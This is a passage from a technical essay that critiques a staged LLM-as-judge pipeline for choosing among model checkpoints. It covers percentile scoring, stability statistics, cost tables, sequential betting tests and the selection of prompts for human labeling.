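Before this comparison, the researchers removed images whose text was so blurred or hidden that people could not tell whether an answer was right. The share of checkpoint pairs that changed order between subsets fell from 32.5% to 11.2%, and agreement between whole rankings rose from 0.61 to 0.84.

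They also tried replacing the mean score with one based on percentiles:

S = P50 − β(P50 − P20) + γ(P80 − P50)

P50 is the median score, and P20 and P80 are the scores below which 20% and 80% of the answers fall. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.25, a checkpoint whose P20, P50 and P80 are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 gets 0.725, while one with 0.74, 0.78 and 0.88 gets 0.785. The second wins despite its lower median because its weaker answers are better. Percentile scoring raised ranking stability from 0.76 to 0.85 and lowered the "worst-case error rate" from 18.3% to 11.7%.

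### Checking the Meta AI figures

In the win-rate table, pointwise scoring and listwise ranking both put the 2,000-step checkpoint first and the 12,000-step checkpoint last. Listwise ranking gave the 2,000-step checkpoint a bigger lead, but a team choosing among these three would also have picked it from the pointwise scores.

The stability figures are hard to reconcile with those leads. On a random subset of 500 samples, a 54% win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points. The 2,000-step checkpoint should therefore beat both others on about 96% of subsets, yet pointwise top-1 consistency was only 0.38. With win rates of 60% to 69%, listwise confidence should be almost 1, but it was 0.83. The reported averages may include closer checkpoints, since the examples mention others at 10,000 and 16,000 steps. Ranking by mean score could also be less stable than ranking by win rate.

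The standard deviations are even less clear. If scores run from 0 to 1, as in the examples, the average of 500 randomly sampled scores can't have a standard deviation above 0.022. The reported 0.112 must therefore measure something else, so the drop to 0.026 may not be a gain in precision.

A more basic limitation is that a stable result can be wrong. The style-biased judge from the running example, which picked the runner-up on 57% of prompts, would choose the wrong checkpoint on more than 99% of 650-prompt subsets. Its top-1 consistency would therefore be higher than any protocol achieved here.

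The pairwise stage also had an easier task because it compared fewer candidates. By chance, each of two equally good finalists would come first on about half of the subsets, while each of five equally good candidates would come first on about a fifth. The rise from 0.82 to 0.89 is therefore not evidence that pairwise judging works better than listwise judging.

Two random subsets of 650 drawn from the same 2,400 samples share about 176 samples, so their results vary about 15% less than those from fresh samples would. This makes each protocol look more stable than it would be on new sets of 650. The final choice can use all 2,400 samples, though, which gives a more precise result than any subset. A team can estimate how much that result would vary by using subsets of 1,200, whose results vary about as much as those from fresh sets of 2,400.

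An appendix compares resampling with ordinary confidence intervals. Resampling agreed with the observed rankings 88% of the time, and the intervals did so 62% of the time. The observed rankings also came from resampling, so the test favours resampling.

The main text's formula may also make the ordinary method look worse than it is. The formula divides the lead by √(σ_A² + σ_B²). If σ is the spread of individual scores, the result is the chance that one random answer from A outscores one from B, which stays close to 50% however many samples are scored. With a lead of 0.02 and a spread of 0.15 for each checkpoint, the formula gives 54%. If σ is instead the standard error of each checkpoint's average over 650 samples, it gives 99%.

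Xu and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline has the highest alignment with human judgment, but they give no figure for agreement with people. In one of their examples, the preferred answer organised the text of an announcement into a structured format. In another, every checkpoint identified the subject correctly, and the answers with more background detail ranked higher. Users may like structure and detail, but a judge that only rewarded formatting and length would have made the same choices.

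Another example, a receipt, is meant to show the weakness of scores. The judge gave different scores to equivalent ways of writing $15.12, and scored wrong answers as high as 0.55. The high scores for wrong answers are a real fault. But ranking doesn't fix the inconsistent scores for equivalent answers, because a ranking has to separate those answers too.

The percentile score misses rare, serious failures because P20 doesn't change if the worst tenth of a checkpoint's answers go from mediocre to disastrous. The gain in stability may still be real, but the error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which choices counted as errors.

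The evidence for curation is the strongest. If nobody can tell whether an answer is right, the judge's verdict on it mostly adds noise. But real users send unreadable images, and a checkpoint that admits it can't read them is better than one that invents the text. It is therefore better to move such images to a separate test that rewards admitting they can't be read than to discard them.

The study is also reasonable evidence that lists can separate close checkpoints more decisively than mean scores. It doesn't establish that the lists picked a better checkpoint, or that a confidence of 0.92 means a 92% chance of being right. The order of the stages makes sense for cost reasons alone. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found, when choosing between prompts, that high agreement between whole rankings doesn't guarantee a stable winner. This applies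 equally to the 0.84 agreement here.

### Running the stages

Suppose a team has ten checkpoints and 800 prompts. Comparing every pair in both orders would take 72,000 calls and 72 million answer tokens. A staged selection costs far less:

| Stage | Calls | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Score all ten checkpoints | 8,000 | 4 million |
| Rank the best five in two opposite orders | 1,600 | 4 million |
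| Compare two finalists in both orders | 1,600 | 1.6 million |
| Total | 11,200 | 9.6 million |

The team can use some of the saved calls for the final comparison. If it expects a judged win rate of 52% and wants the 3,860 deciding prompts calculated earlier, the last stage takes 7,720 calls and 7.7 million tokens. The total is still only 22% of the full round robin, though generating two answers to each prompt would add to it. These prompts should be new, because the finalists were selected partly through luck on the first 800.

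The filter should drop checkpoints that are far enough behind the leader, rather than always keep a fixed number. In the earlier example with paired scores, the difference between two checkpoints had a standard error of 0.034 points. If the team drops only checkpoints more than three standard errors (0.10 points) behind the leader, the chance of dropping the best one through random error is at most about 1%, even if it has nine equally good rivals. But a filter can't recover a checkpoint that the judge's bias has removed, so it's sensible to keep the last checkpoint as a default candidate.

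A cautious filter may remove none of the late checkpoints. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that adaptive methods save less when models are close and may need almost the full benchmark. If ten checkpoints are still too close to separate after 800 prompts, a team without a larger budget can keep the last checkpoint.

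Stopping as soon as a lead looks significant also saves prompts, but it needs a test designed for repeated checks. If two checkpoints are equally good and a team runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test after each tenth of its prompts, the team will find a false difference about 19% of the time. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a type of test that allows a check after every result.

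The team bets imaginary money against the claim that the new checkpoint is no better. In a simple version for win-or-lose verdicts, it starts with one unit. Each win for the new checkpoint multiplies the money by 1.1, and each loss multiplies it by 0.9. If the new checkpoint is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the team can stop when it gets there. This typically takes about 200 deciding prompts at a win rate of 60%, and about 600 at 55%, where a fixed-size test needs 617.

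At 52%, the same bets lose money on average, and the test will probably never finish. Smaller bets would work but take longer when the lead is large. Zhou and colleagues average over many bet sizes, so they don't have to guess the right one. Their method can also show that the change is too small to matter, which is often the most useful result for two late checkpoints.

In their setting, by contrast, people supply the final labels and a judge chooses which prompts they see. Their work usefully corrects the last stage of the Meta AI pipeline, which sends people only the low-confidence cases. A judge can be confident and wrong, and people can't catch those mistakes if they never see the prompts. The usual rule for reducing variance also sends people few of the prompts that the judge is sure about. In simulations, that rule needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%,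 because a rare confident mistake could still outweigh much of the other evidence.

The team should therefore give every prompt on which the finalists' answers differ some chance of being selected for human labeling. It can select uncertain prompts more often, as long as it records each prompt's chance of selection and weights the resulting label by one divided by that chance.
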